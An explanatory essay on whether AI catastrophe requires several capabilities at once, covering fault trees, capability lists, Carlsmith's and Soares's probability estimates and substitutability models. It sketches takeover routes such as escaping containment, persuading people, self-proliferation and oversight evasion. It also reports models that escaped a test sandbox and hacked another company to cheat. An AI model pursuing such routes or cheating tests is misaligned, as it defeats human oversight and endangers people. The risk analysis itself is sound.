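# Does AI catastrophe need several capabilities at once? How to test the weakest-link argument

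## The argument that the slowest skill sets the danger date

An AI catastrophe is a disaster on the scale of a whole society, or of humanity, in which AI plays a decisive part. Researchers disagree widely about how likely one is, partly because they disagree about what an AI system would have to be able to do to bring it about. In many scenarios, the system needs several abilities at once. It has to plan a long campaign, break into computers, persuade people to help, and get money and equipment. If all four abilities are indispensable, a system with only three cannot cause the catastrophe, which stays out of reach until the last ability matures. This reasoning is called the weakest-link gating argument.

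In 2025, Michael Vermeer made a version of this argument for a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that works on national security. His team of three examined whether an AI system could kill every human through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try. They thought nuclear war would probably fall short because people are too numerous and dispersed. Engineered pathogens and very potent greenhouse gases might suffice in principle, though either plan would be immensely hard to carry out. The AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human support. Vermeer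 concludes that the plan would fail if any of the four were missing.

### The premises

Written out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. A catastrophe requires capabilities A, B, C and D.
2. Each capability has a minimum level, and below that level the attempt fails, however strong the other three are.
3. AI systems reach the four levels at different times.
4. Therefore the danger begins when they reach the last one.

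If t₁ to t₄ are the dates when AI systems reach the four levels, the danger date is T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄). The gating capability is the one still missing just before T.

Two further premises usually go unstated. One is that the AI system itself must have all four capabilities, with no person or outside service filling a gap. The other is that no other route to an equally bad outcome has fewer requirements. A route here means one way a catastrophe could happen, described by the steps and capabilities it needs.

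There is also a gap between Premise 1 and the conclusion. Under Premise 1, the four capabilities are necessary for catastrophe, which makes T only the earliest possible date. To conclude that the danger *begins* at T, we must also assume that the four are jointly sufficient, so that a system with all of them needs nothing else to cause a catastrophe.

The difference is easy to miss because some papers set out chains of conditions that look like Vermeer's list but make the opposite claim. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives such a chain for a fast catastrophe: a superintelligent system exists, it has or quickly acquires the critical knowledge, it quickly uses that knowledge to gain control over something capable of catastrophic damage, the knowledge and control together make it competent to do the damage, and misuse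 follows soon after. Luuk states that these conditions together are sufficient for the catastrophe, and leaves open whether other conditions would also produce it. Breaking one link in Luuk's chain therefore prevents only that route to catastrophe, whereas breaking one in Vermeer's, if Vermeer is right, rules out extinction by AI altogether.

Logicians call a requirement conjunctive when it joins its parts with "and", and disjunctive when it joins them with "or". Real scenarios mix the two. TakeOverBench, a website that the campaign groups PauseAI and Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026, describes four ways AI might take over and lists capabilities for each. Takeover with weapons of mass destruction has seven entries, takeover by persuasion six, collusion among AI systems in powerful positions three, and takeover by self-improvement only one, skill at AI development. The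 first three routes are conjunctive, but the set of four is disjunctive because any one route would be enough. The formula therefore needs a second step. Each route's date is the latest date among its capabilities, and the danger date is the earliest of the four route dates.

### A four-skill example

As an invented example, suppose that AI systems become good enough at planning in year 2, at hacking in year 3, at persuasion in year 5 and at acquiring resources in year 12. If every premise holds, the danger begins in year 12, and resource acquisition is the only capability still missing between year 5 and year 12. The table changes one assumption at a time.

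| What changes | Danger begins |
|---|---|
| Nothing: all premises hold | Year 12 |
| A second route needs only planning and hacking | Year 3 |
| A human accomplice supplies the money and equipment | Year 5 |
| Persuasion keeps improving, and by year 8 it is good enough to make people hand over resources | Year 8 |
| All four skills cross their minimum levels during year 12 | Year 12, with no warning period |
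| The route also needs a fifth capability, which arrives in year 20 | Year 20 |

An incomplete list of requirements makes the estimate too early, and anyone who treats four impressive skills as proof of imminent danger may be making that mistake. The errors in the second, third and fourth rows make the estimate too late, which could get people killed, because an observer waiting for year 12 would have between four and nine years less than expected. In the fifth row the formula gives the right answer, but the argument is still of little use, because its practical appeal is the seven years between the third skill and the fourth, when people can see the danger developing and do something about it.

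### What counts as a capability, and what counts as a catastrophe

An AI system that is able to cause a catastrophe may not cause one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) identifies three factors behind any scenario in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The systems need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives them access and opportunity. Strictly speaking, the gating argument concerns only the capabilities.

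Vermeer's list mixes abilities, propensities and access. Persuading people and surviving without them are abilities. The objective of causing extinction is a propensity, and control of physical systems depends at least partly on what access people grant. These differences affect the timing, because abilities tend to improve over years of development, whereas someone can give a system a harmful objective or connect it to a chemical plant in an afternoon. A forecaster who extrapolates trends in test scores therefore has some chance of dating the two abilities, but very little chance of dating the other two conditions. The conditions are also not fully independent, since a sufficiently persuasive AI might convince people to give it control of the physical systems.

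The abilities that AI must supply also depend on whose plan it is. In an autonomous takeover, AI systems gain lasting power over humanity on their own initiative, and must have or acquire every ability the plan needs. In misuse, people use AI to cause harm on purpose, and they bring abilities of their own. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares misuse to a ladder in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026). A state, a criminal group or a laboratory starts with many of the rungs in place (expertise, money, materials, access), and AI adds some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore put a well-equipped organisation within reach of the goal while leaving a novice far from it. Safety documents often cover only one of the two cases. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of contributing to catastrophe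 through its own actions, but explicitly excluded threats in which deliberate human wrongdoing plays a central role.

The length of the list also depends on how bad the outcome has to be. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three existential endpoints: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster is sub-existential, however many people it kills, if the survivors can recover and rebuild their institutions. Vermeer's team used the most severe endpoint, extinction. They calculated that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

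That choice of endpoint is why Vermeer's list includes the fourth item, since an AI needs to manage without humans only if it intends to leave none alive. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory made the related objection that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The analogy is loose, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in the country, but it is still true that the requirements for taking over are not the same as those for killing everyone directly.

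### Jaggedness

The argument matters because AI skills advance unevenly, at least by human standards, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines jaggedness against a human baseline, so a system that beats people by the same margin at everything counts as perfectly smooth. In the paper's worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about two standard deviations above the average of human experts in a mathematics competition, and about one standard deviation below the human average on a set of visual puzzles.

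Morris and colleagues come close to making the gating argument. They suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a complicated plan across several domains without human help, and so arguably poses less risk of escaping control than a smooth one. They also warn that a jagged system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and poor judgement elsewhere could invite misuse or cause accidents. Both suggestions are hypotheses, and Morris and colleagues call for empirical work on how jaggedness relates to real harm.

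*On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and so reach different outlooks. The gating argument supports judging AI by its worst performances, but only on the skills that a route to catastrophe needs. A model's failure to count the objects in a photograph is not reassuring if the route doesn't involve counting objects.

### Reassurance and guidance

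People use the argument in two ways. The first is as reassurance that the danger is not here yet, because several of the necessary skills are still missing. Vermeer uses it in roughly this way. He grants that someone might build an AI that meets all four of his requirements, perhaps by accident, but he still rejects a precautionary halt to AI development. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues made a similar but more cautious argument that loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities over long periods in the real world, which systems at that time could not do. They added that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities, or what level, would be enough.

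This kind of reassurance becomes outdated quickly. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them cheat on the test. This was far from taking over the world, but the models combined several skills in a real network, with nobody directing the attack.

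Developers also cite missing capabilities as a reason to consider a risk low. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because it judged that the model was still well below the level of the company's human researchers and engineers.

The argument's second use is to guide action. If the lack of one capability blocks a route to catastrophe, that capability is the one to watch or withhold. TakeOverBench tracks test scores for the skills in its scenarios for this reason. Luuk looks for the link in his chain that governments could most easily keep broken, and settles on restricting what AI systems can control and what they know, rather than limiting their intelligence. Anthropic has withheld capabilities in practice by releasing one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in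 biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

These two uses need different amounts of evidence. Withholding a capability makes sense if one serious route to catastrophe requires it, even if other routes stay open. Reassurance about catastrophe in general requires a missing capability on every route, including those nobody has written down. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that blocking a pathway can lower the risk from that pathway, but that a claim about overall risk requires examining the alternatives. Much of what is wrong with the argument in public debate comes from treating evidence that only justifies withholding a capability as grounds for general reassurance.

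### The main objections

- **The skills may arrive together.** *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that persuasion, AI research and other dangerous skills all depend heavily on general intelligence, and that if one did lag, the others would be highly developed by the time it came.
- **One skill may replace another**, and skill at AI research is a special case, because a system that has it can work on its own shortcomings.
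- **People may supply what the AI lacks**, as in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, where a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI uses it to seize power.
- **Other routes may need fewer skills.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts several independent catastrophic risks, among them misuse and gradual takeover, and notes that solving the technical problem of alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) would by itself remove only one.

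Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) warns against assuming that AI will keep improving at what it already does but never acquire the skills it lacks. The gating argument does not imply this, since its third premise gives every skill a date. But people using the argument can easily slip from "AI lacks this skill now" to "AI will lack it for a long time", and only a forecast can support the second claim.

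### Who judges it, and in what order

Developers usually make the case first, because they have the models and the internal test results, and outside evaluators then check it. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the overall argument missed the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate that research. This objection concerns the second premise, because the developer may have found a real gap and still have set the minimum level too high.

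Regulators have to decide what the implications are for the public, and people outside AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with the cybersecurity agency, the departments of defence, energy and health, and the national laboratories. Their tests would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a given model. Forecasters supply the dates in the third premise, but they can do so only after someone tells them which capability to forecast and at what level.

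That dependence determines most of the order of work. The assessor first lists what each route requires, then asks which of the required skills could replace one another and how likely the whole sequence is to succeed when every step has to work. The assessor next measures current systems and estimates when the route opens, then corrects the estimate for the skills that human accomplices would bring and searches for routes that need only one skill or that the original list missed. After that, a developer can consider resting a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) on the missing capability, or a government can consider deliberately keeping systems from gaining it. Both would still have to ask how much harm the system could do with the skills it already has.

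## Writing down what each route to catastrophe requires

Engineers often draw a fault tree to work out how a complicated system could fail. They put the failure at the top, write its possible causes underneath, then the causes of those, and continue until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. Gates connect each event to its causes. With an AND gate, the event happens only if all the causes below it do, while with an OR gate, any one is enough. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the method's first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

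Fault trees work for dates as well as for probabilities. The output of an AND gate takes the latest of its input dates, and the output of an OR gate takes the earliest. Engineers also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of bottom events that are enough to cause the top one. A missing capability rules out the catastrophe only if it belongs to every minimal cut set.

### Two trees in words

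The simple tree below for an autonomous takeover combines the factors that Bengio and colleagues list (capability, propensity and opportunity) with alternatives from Sotala's 2018 book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*.

- AI systems gain lasting power over humanity if all of these happen (AND):
  - They act against human control, because training gave them goals nobody intended OR because someone told them to.
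  - They get room to act, because they escape OR their owners release them OR people follow their advice so faithfully that confinement means nothing.
  - They become powerful enough, by improving themselves into superintelligence OR through a few decisive skills OR because people gradually hand over important functions.
  - People fail to regain control, because they notice too late OR their countermeasures fail.

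Persuasion can appear twice in this tree, because an AI might talk its way out of confinement and later use the same skill to gain power. An assessor who treats these as separate hurdles, each with its own chance of failure, counts the same doubt about the AI's persuasive skill twice.

For a human group that uses AI to cause mass harm, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a three-part outline. The hazard is a model with relevant weapons knowledge, the event is the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A tree at the same level of generality would be:

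- A group causes mass deaths with AI's help if all of these happen (AND):
  - The group wants to cause mass deaths.
  - It has a capable model, because it gets round the safeguards on a public one OR downloads one without safeguards OR steals one.
  - It has the expertise, because its members have it OR the model supplies it.
  - It has the money, materials and facilities, because it starts with them OR acquires them.
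  - Nobody stops the group in time.
  - Defences fail to limit the harm.

The AI's expertise is under an OR gate here, so a gap in the model's knowledge closes the route only to groups that cannot fill it themselves. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) adds that hired crowdworkers or another AI system can sometimes fill such a gap.

Both trees are static, and Jackson and colleagues warn that a static diagram leaves out how real attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. The trees also treat graded skills as yes-or-no events, so somebody has to choose a cut-off. Sotala's blog post about the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, notes that the cut-off depends on the world's defences. A level of skill in biological warfare that would be catastrophic against weak defences might achieve little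 against strong ones, so a route to catastrophe can open without any improvement in AI if defences weaken.

### Barrett and Baum's tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a much more detailed tree for one family of scenarios. In these, humans build a "seed" AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds people in every respect, gains control, and causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

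1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody builds the seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The six do not include hacking, persuasion or resource acquisition, because Barrett and Baum assume that the AI gains all three through self-improvement. One of their options for the seed AI is a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at coding and AI research. On that branch, the AI does not need to start with the broad skills on which the gating argument depends.

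Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought the numbers too uncertain to estimate without much more research. In places they were also unsure which gate to use. They considered four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, but could not tell whether any one would be enough or all four were necessary, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure has an independent 50 percent chance of failing. The chance that safety fails is about 6 percent if all four measures must fail, but about 94 percent if a single failure is enough. Knowing which gate is right would help much more than better estimates of the four probabilities.

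Gates are also easy to get wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures for containing a superintelligence fail. In the next sentence, they restate this as a superintelligence emerging *and* escaping containment. The second version makes more sense, since a superintelligence that stays contained has not taken over.

### Crucial capabilities and major strategic advantage

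Sotala objects that discussion of AI risk concentrates on a single story, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Such a specific story is easy to attack, because every added detail is another thing that might not happen, and it distracts people from the alternatives. An AI would need only its crucial capabilities, meaning those sufficient for the harm in question, and would not have to be superhuman at everything. Sotala focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but says that there are surely others and that many combinations could be equally dangerous.

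Sotala also changes the top event. The usual story ends with a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority, technological or otherwise, to dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage worldwide and at least ten million deaths. An AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the process would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world.

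This lower bar considerably weakens the gating argument, because an AI could lack a skill needed for world domination and still be capable of causing a disaster that kills tens of millions. An AI also might not wait until it was sure to win. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several systems with conflicting goals each expect a rival to strike first, so they attack early despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

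### Four lists of dangerous capabilities

Several publications have tried to identify which skills belong at the bottom of such trees. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over. Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for, and Bengio and colleagues list seven linked to loss of control. TakeOverBench tracks eight, drawn from Shevlane and colleagues' list.

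| Capability | Bostrom | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | TakeOverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strategising | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities | Long-horizon planning |
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion | Persuasion and manipulation |
| Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence | – | Cyber-offence |
| Improving AI | Intelligence amplification | AI development | – | AI development |
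| Weapons and technology | Technology research | Weapons acquisition | – | Weapons acquisition |
| Knowing its own situation | – | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
| Copying itself | – | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Self-proliferation |
| Deception | – | Deception | Deception | – |
| Politics | – | Political strategy | – | Political strategy |
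| Making money | Economic productivity | – | – | – |
| Reading minds and motives | – | – | Theory of mind | – |
| Evading oversight | – | – | Oversight evasion | – |

Only planning and persuasion appear on all four lists. Economic productivity appears only on Bostrom's list, and theory of mind and oversight evasion appear only on that of Bengio and colleagues. Some differences are only about labels. For example, Shevlane and colleagues include earning money under self-proliferation, and Bengio and colleagues discuss offensive cyber skills in their text but leave them out of their table. Other differences reflect the purpose of the list. Bengio and colleagues are concerned with AI escaping control, so they have less reason to include weapons. The agreement between Shevlane and colleagues and TakeOverBench is not independent evidence, because one list was copied from the other.

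Putting an AND gate over any of these lists would be a mistake. Shevlane and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues both call their lists non-exhaustive, and neither claims that a catastrophe needs every item. Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities, but leave the question of which combinations are most dangerous to further research. In 2026, experts still disagreed about which combination of capabilities a catastrophe would need and at what level, so a claim that AI has "four of the seven necessary capabilities" has very little support.

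The number of items is also partly arbitrary. The self-proliferation entry in Shevlane and colleagues' list covers breaking out of a computer environment, exploiting weaknesses in monitoring, earning money, buying computing power and running many other AI systems. Splitting it into five entries would lengthen the list from nine items to thirteen.

### How the choice of steps changes the answer

Splitting a step into smaller ones should not change a route's overall probability. If an AI has a 50 percent chance of acquiring enough resources, the chances of the smaller steps involved should multiply to 50 percent. But people tend to give each new step a moderate-sounding probability without raising it to compensate for the split. The table shows how the overall probability of an invented four-step route changes as an assessor keeps dividing the steps and gives each one 70 percent.

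| Number of steps | Answer at 70 percent per step | Probability per step that would keep the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 percent | 70 percent |
| 8 | 6 percent | 84 percent |
| 16 | 0.3 percent | 91 percent |

The world is the same in all three rows, but the risk in the last is about seventy times smaller than in the first.

With OR gates, a pessimist can inflate the estimated risk by listing more scenarios, just as a sceptic can shrink it by listing more steps. Six independent routes with a 10 percent chance each give a total of 47 percent, and twelve give 72 percent. But if the twelve are the same route described in different ways, the total is still 10 percent.

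Correlation makes both errors worse. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, although AI capabilities tend to improve together. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Correlation between two skills raises the risk on a route that needs both and lowers it on a route that needs either one. If each skill has a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date, the chance of getting both is 25 percent if they are independent and 50 percent if they always arrive together. The chance of getting at least one falls from 75 to 50 percent.

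Modelling all these links soon becomes impractical. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have forty-five. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data were so poor, because the extra detail can make the results seem more accurate than they are.

### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's reply

The best-known estimate of this kind is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power works in the real world, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. He gives each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

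| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80 percent |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still look attractive to deploy | 40 percent |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65 percent |
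| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40 percent |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, with an AI's awareness of its own situation as a separate precondition.

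Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI, thought Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which has three premises: that the systems are feasible, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and that unsafe ones disempower humanity. Soares gave these premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent.

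Carlsmith's estimate for the three-premise version was still about 5 percent. Halving the number of steps had not changed his result, so it is hard to blame the low estimate on how many steps he used. He and Soares also disagreed by a factor of fifteen over the same premises. Most of their dispute must be about what the world is like, and some of it is about capabilities. Carlsmith found it harder to imagine AI gaining a decisive advantage if it had to rely on persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons instead of advanced nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking. Soares thought those technologies would easily be enough and expected that a system that thought well enough would get them.

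Soares's *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires several conditions to hold at once. In his account, the world has to allow a safe way of using advanced AI, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making it safe, and the organisation that builds it has to behave sensibly. He argues that a failure in any of the three is enough for ruin, and he puts the probability of ruin at more than 90 percent.

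This is the same bias in reverse, since splitting the conditions for survival into smaller ones makes survival look less likely. Soares anticipates this objection and accepts that the conditions are correlated, which makes the chance of survival higher than the product of their individual probabilities. But he sees little hope in this, because he thinks the correlation comes from humanity's general incompetence. He also accepts that some conditions can substitute for others.

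A commenter called titotal noticed a bigger gap. Soares never states the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar and that machines overtook people at the board game Go very quickly. That is a reason to expect very capable AI, but success at Go doesn't show which skills a takeover needs. Soares's argument gives many ways for safety to fail once an AI is powerful enough, but it can't establish when an AI reaches that point, which is the subject of the gating argument.

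### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, named the sceptic's error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2016). His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each stage and multiplied these to get about 2 percent overall.

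Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that prediction markets in late March 2016 are better evidence that Silver was wrong than Trump's victory alone, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Trump had passed four stages by then, and Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's later probabilities did not reflect that. The article also attributes the error to people's reluctance to give high probabilities and their habit of treating optional stages as compulsory. For example, the sixth stage, a fight at the party convention, became unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth.

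The same thing can happen with AI skills. Suppose an assessor gives planning, hacking, persuasion and resource acquisition a 50 percent chance each, judging each from today's position. The product is 6 percent. But if AI has mastered the first three, it has advanced a long way, and the fourth is much more likely than it looks now. If the probabilities are instead 50, 70, 80 and 90 percent, each conditional on AI having the earlier skills, the product is 25 percent.

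Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and the errors come from bad numbers and unnecessary steps, so Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that people should never reason in stages like this. The method also makes disagreements easier to locate. Carlsmith and Soares found theirs quickly because both had put numbers on the same three sentences.

### Rules for building a tree

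A few habits protect against both errors.

1. Fix the outcome, the deadline and the actor before listing any steps. "AI kills ten million people by 2035 with human help" and "AI takes over the world by itself" need separate trees.
2. Try to tell a believable story in which the catastrophe happens without a given step. If you can, the step is optional, and the alternative belongs beside it under an OR gate.
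3. Estimate each step as if all the earlier ones had already happened. It helps to imagine the news reports from that world and ask what else would probably be true in it.
4. Split a step only when there is separate evidence about its parts. Estimate the whole step before splitting it, and if the parts multiply to a different number, find out which estimate is wrong.
5. When adding a route, add only the probability that earlier routes have not already covered. For two routes, this means P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).
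6. Build the tree for survival as well. If the chance of catastrophe from one tree and the chance of survival from the other do not add up to 100 percent, at least one of them is wrong.
7. Put an "other" branch under every OR gate, as Barrett and Baum often do. Jackson and colleagues warn that a total based only on listed scenarios may amount to a lower bound on the risk, and no list is certain to be complete.

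Having two people build trees separately is also useful. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing several models with different assumptions, since the same safety measures may prove most helpful across models even when estimates of the total risk differ widely. For the gating argument, the assessors can check whether the same capability is indispensable in both trees. If it sits under an AND gate in one and an OR gate in the other, they need to resolve the difference before forecasting when the capability will arrive.

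## Deciding whether one skill can replace another

A skill belongs under an OR gate if anything else could replace it, and under an AND gate if nothing could. A requirement is compensatory if strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, and non-compensatory if each skill has to reach its own minimum. The weakest-link gating argument works only for non-compensatory requirements, so anyone who uses it needs a reason to think the listed skills can't replace one another.

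### Three formulas and one uneven system

Suppose x₁ to x₄ are an AI system's scores out of 100 for planning, hacking, persuasion and resource acquisition, and a plan needs an overall score S of at least 60. There are three common ways to calculate S:

- Weighted sum (compensatory): S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, with weights that add up to 1.
- Minimum (non-compensatory): S = min(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄).
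- Constant elasticity of substitution, or CES: S = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ + w₃x₃^ρ + w₄x₄^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Economists use CES to describe how easily one input can replace another, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. CES is close to the weighted sum when σ is very large and close to the minimum when σ is near 0. At σ = 1, it is a weighted geometric mean. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

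The table shows a hypothetical system that scores 80 for planning, 90 for hacking, 70 for persuasion and 20 for resource acquisition, with all four skills weighted equally.

| Elasticity σ | Overall score | Reaches 60? | Resource score it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (weighted sum) | 65 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | Yes | 18 |
| 1 | 56 | No | 26 |
| 0.5 | 46 | No | 35 |
| 0 (minimum) | 20 | No | 60 |

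The last column matters most for forecasting. A system might go from 20 to 26 in a few months but take years to reach 60, so people who disagree about σ will also disagree about dates.

Even when skills are complements, a low score on one doesn't always rule out passing. At σ = 0.5, a resource score of 20 caps the overall score at 80, however high the other scores are. That cap is above the pass mark of 60, so a system that scored 180 on each of the other three skills, far off the top of the scale, would just pass. A resource score of 10 would cap the overall score at 40, so the system would fail whatever its other scores. These calculations assume that a score of 80 means comparable things for hacking and persuasion, which nobody has established.

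### Evidence from tests

Exam designers have a similar problem. Item response theory, a statistical method for estimating hidden skills from right and wrong answers, has a version of each formula. Both versions use the S-shaped curve L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns a margin of skill over difficulty into a probability of success. The compensatory version adds the margins and applies the curve once. The non-compensatory version applies the curve to each margin separately and multiplies the results. If the difficulty is 60 for every skill and ten points make one unit, the invented system has margins of 2, 3, 1 and −4. Its chance of success is 88 percent in the compensatory version and about 1 percent in the non-compensatory one.

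Data often can't show which version is right. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) notes that earlier studies found the two fitted almost equally well, especially when the skills were highly correlated. The difference shows up in people who are strong in one skill and weak in another. To find out whether hacking can make up for poor persuasion, researchers therefore need to test systems that are good at one and bad at the other, because systems with similar ability in both would give nearly the same results either way.

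Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a case where strength in one skill did not make up for weakness in another. They gave small open-weight language models 1,040 planning puzzles, and a non-compensatory statistical model with two skills explained the answers best. One skill was judging which actions are possible now and what each would change, and the other was judging which goals are reachable and what has to happen on the way. Larger language models with more room to reason were better at judging actions but hardly better at judging goals.

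The evidence that one skill cannot replace another is modest. The non-compensatory model, in which strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another, predicted 86.1 percent of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7 percent for the compensatory model. The largest system tested had only 27 billion parameters, and all the questions came from one set of planning puzzles, so skills might combine differently on broader tests. Still, most lists of dangerous capabilities include planning as a single entry, though it may depend on several skills and be limited by the weakest one.

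### Three tests of necessity

A plan can depend on a step without depending on the AI's own skill at that step. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this distinction into a model of the economy. In the model, tasks are complements, so the weakest task limits total output, but either people or machines can do each one. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, but they have done it by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a GPS-guided tractor. Similarly, a takeover may be impossible without money, but the AI doesn't have to be good at earning it.

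Three questions help to decide whether the AI itself needs a skill:

1. Can it buy the skill, hire someone who has it, or find it in a tool or another model?
2. Can speed or a large number of copies make up for the weakness?
3. Can it change the plan so that the skill no longer matters?

The skill is necessary only if all three answers are no. A yes counts only if the substitute is good enough, is available in time and doesn't depend on something else the AI lacks. For example, hiring a hacker takes money and some persuasion, and running a thousand copies takes a lot of computers.

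| Skill | Buy or borrow it? | Use speed or copies? | Change the plan? | Does the AI need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Partly: others can supply a plan, but someone has to adapt it | Partly, if failed attempts are cheap | Yes, if people hand over power gradually | Yes, for a deliberate takeover without human planners |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes, where attempts are cheap to repeat | Yes, if people grant access | No |
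| Persuasion | Often: payment may work instead | Yes, if any of many people would do | Often | Only if the plan depends on particular people |
| Resource acquisition | Yes, from an owner or backer | Partly: copies can earn money but cost money to run | Partly, with a cheaper plan | No, but it needs the resources |
| Physical action | Yes, through workers or existing machines | Rarely: many physical processes take a fixed time | Rarely: computers need power and repairs | No, but someone or something has to act |

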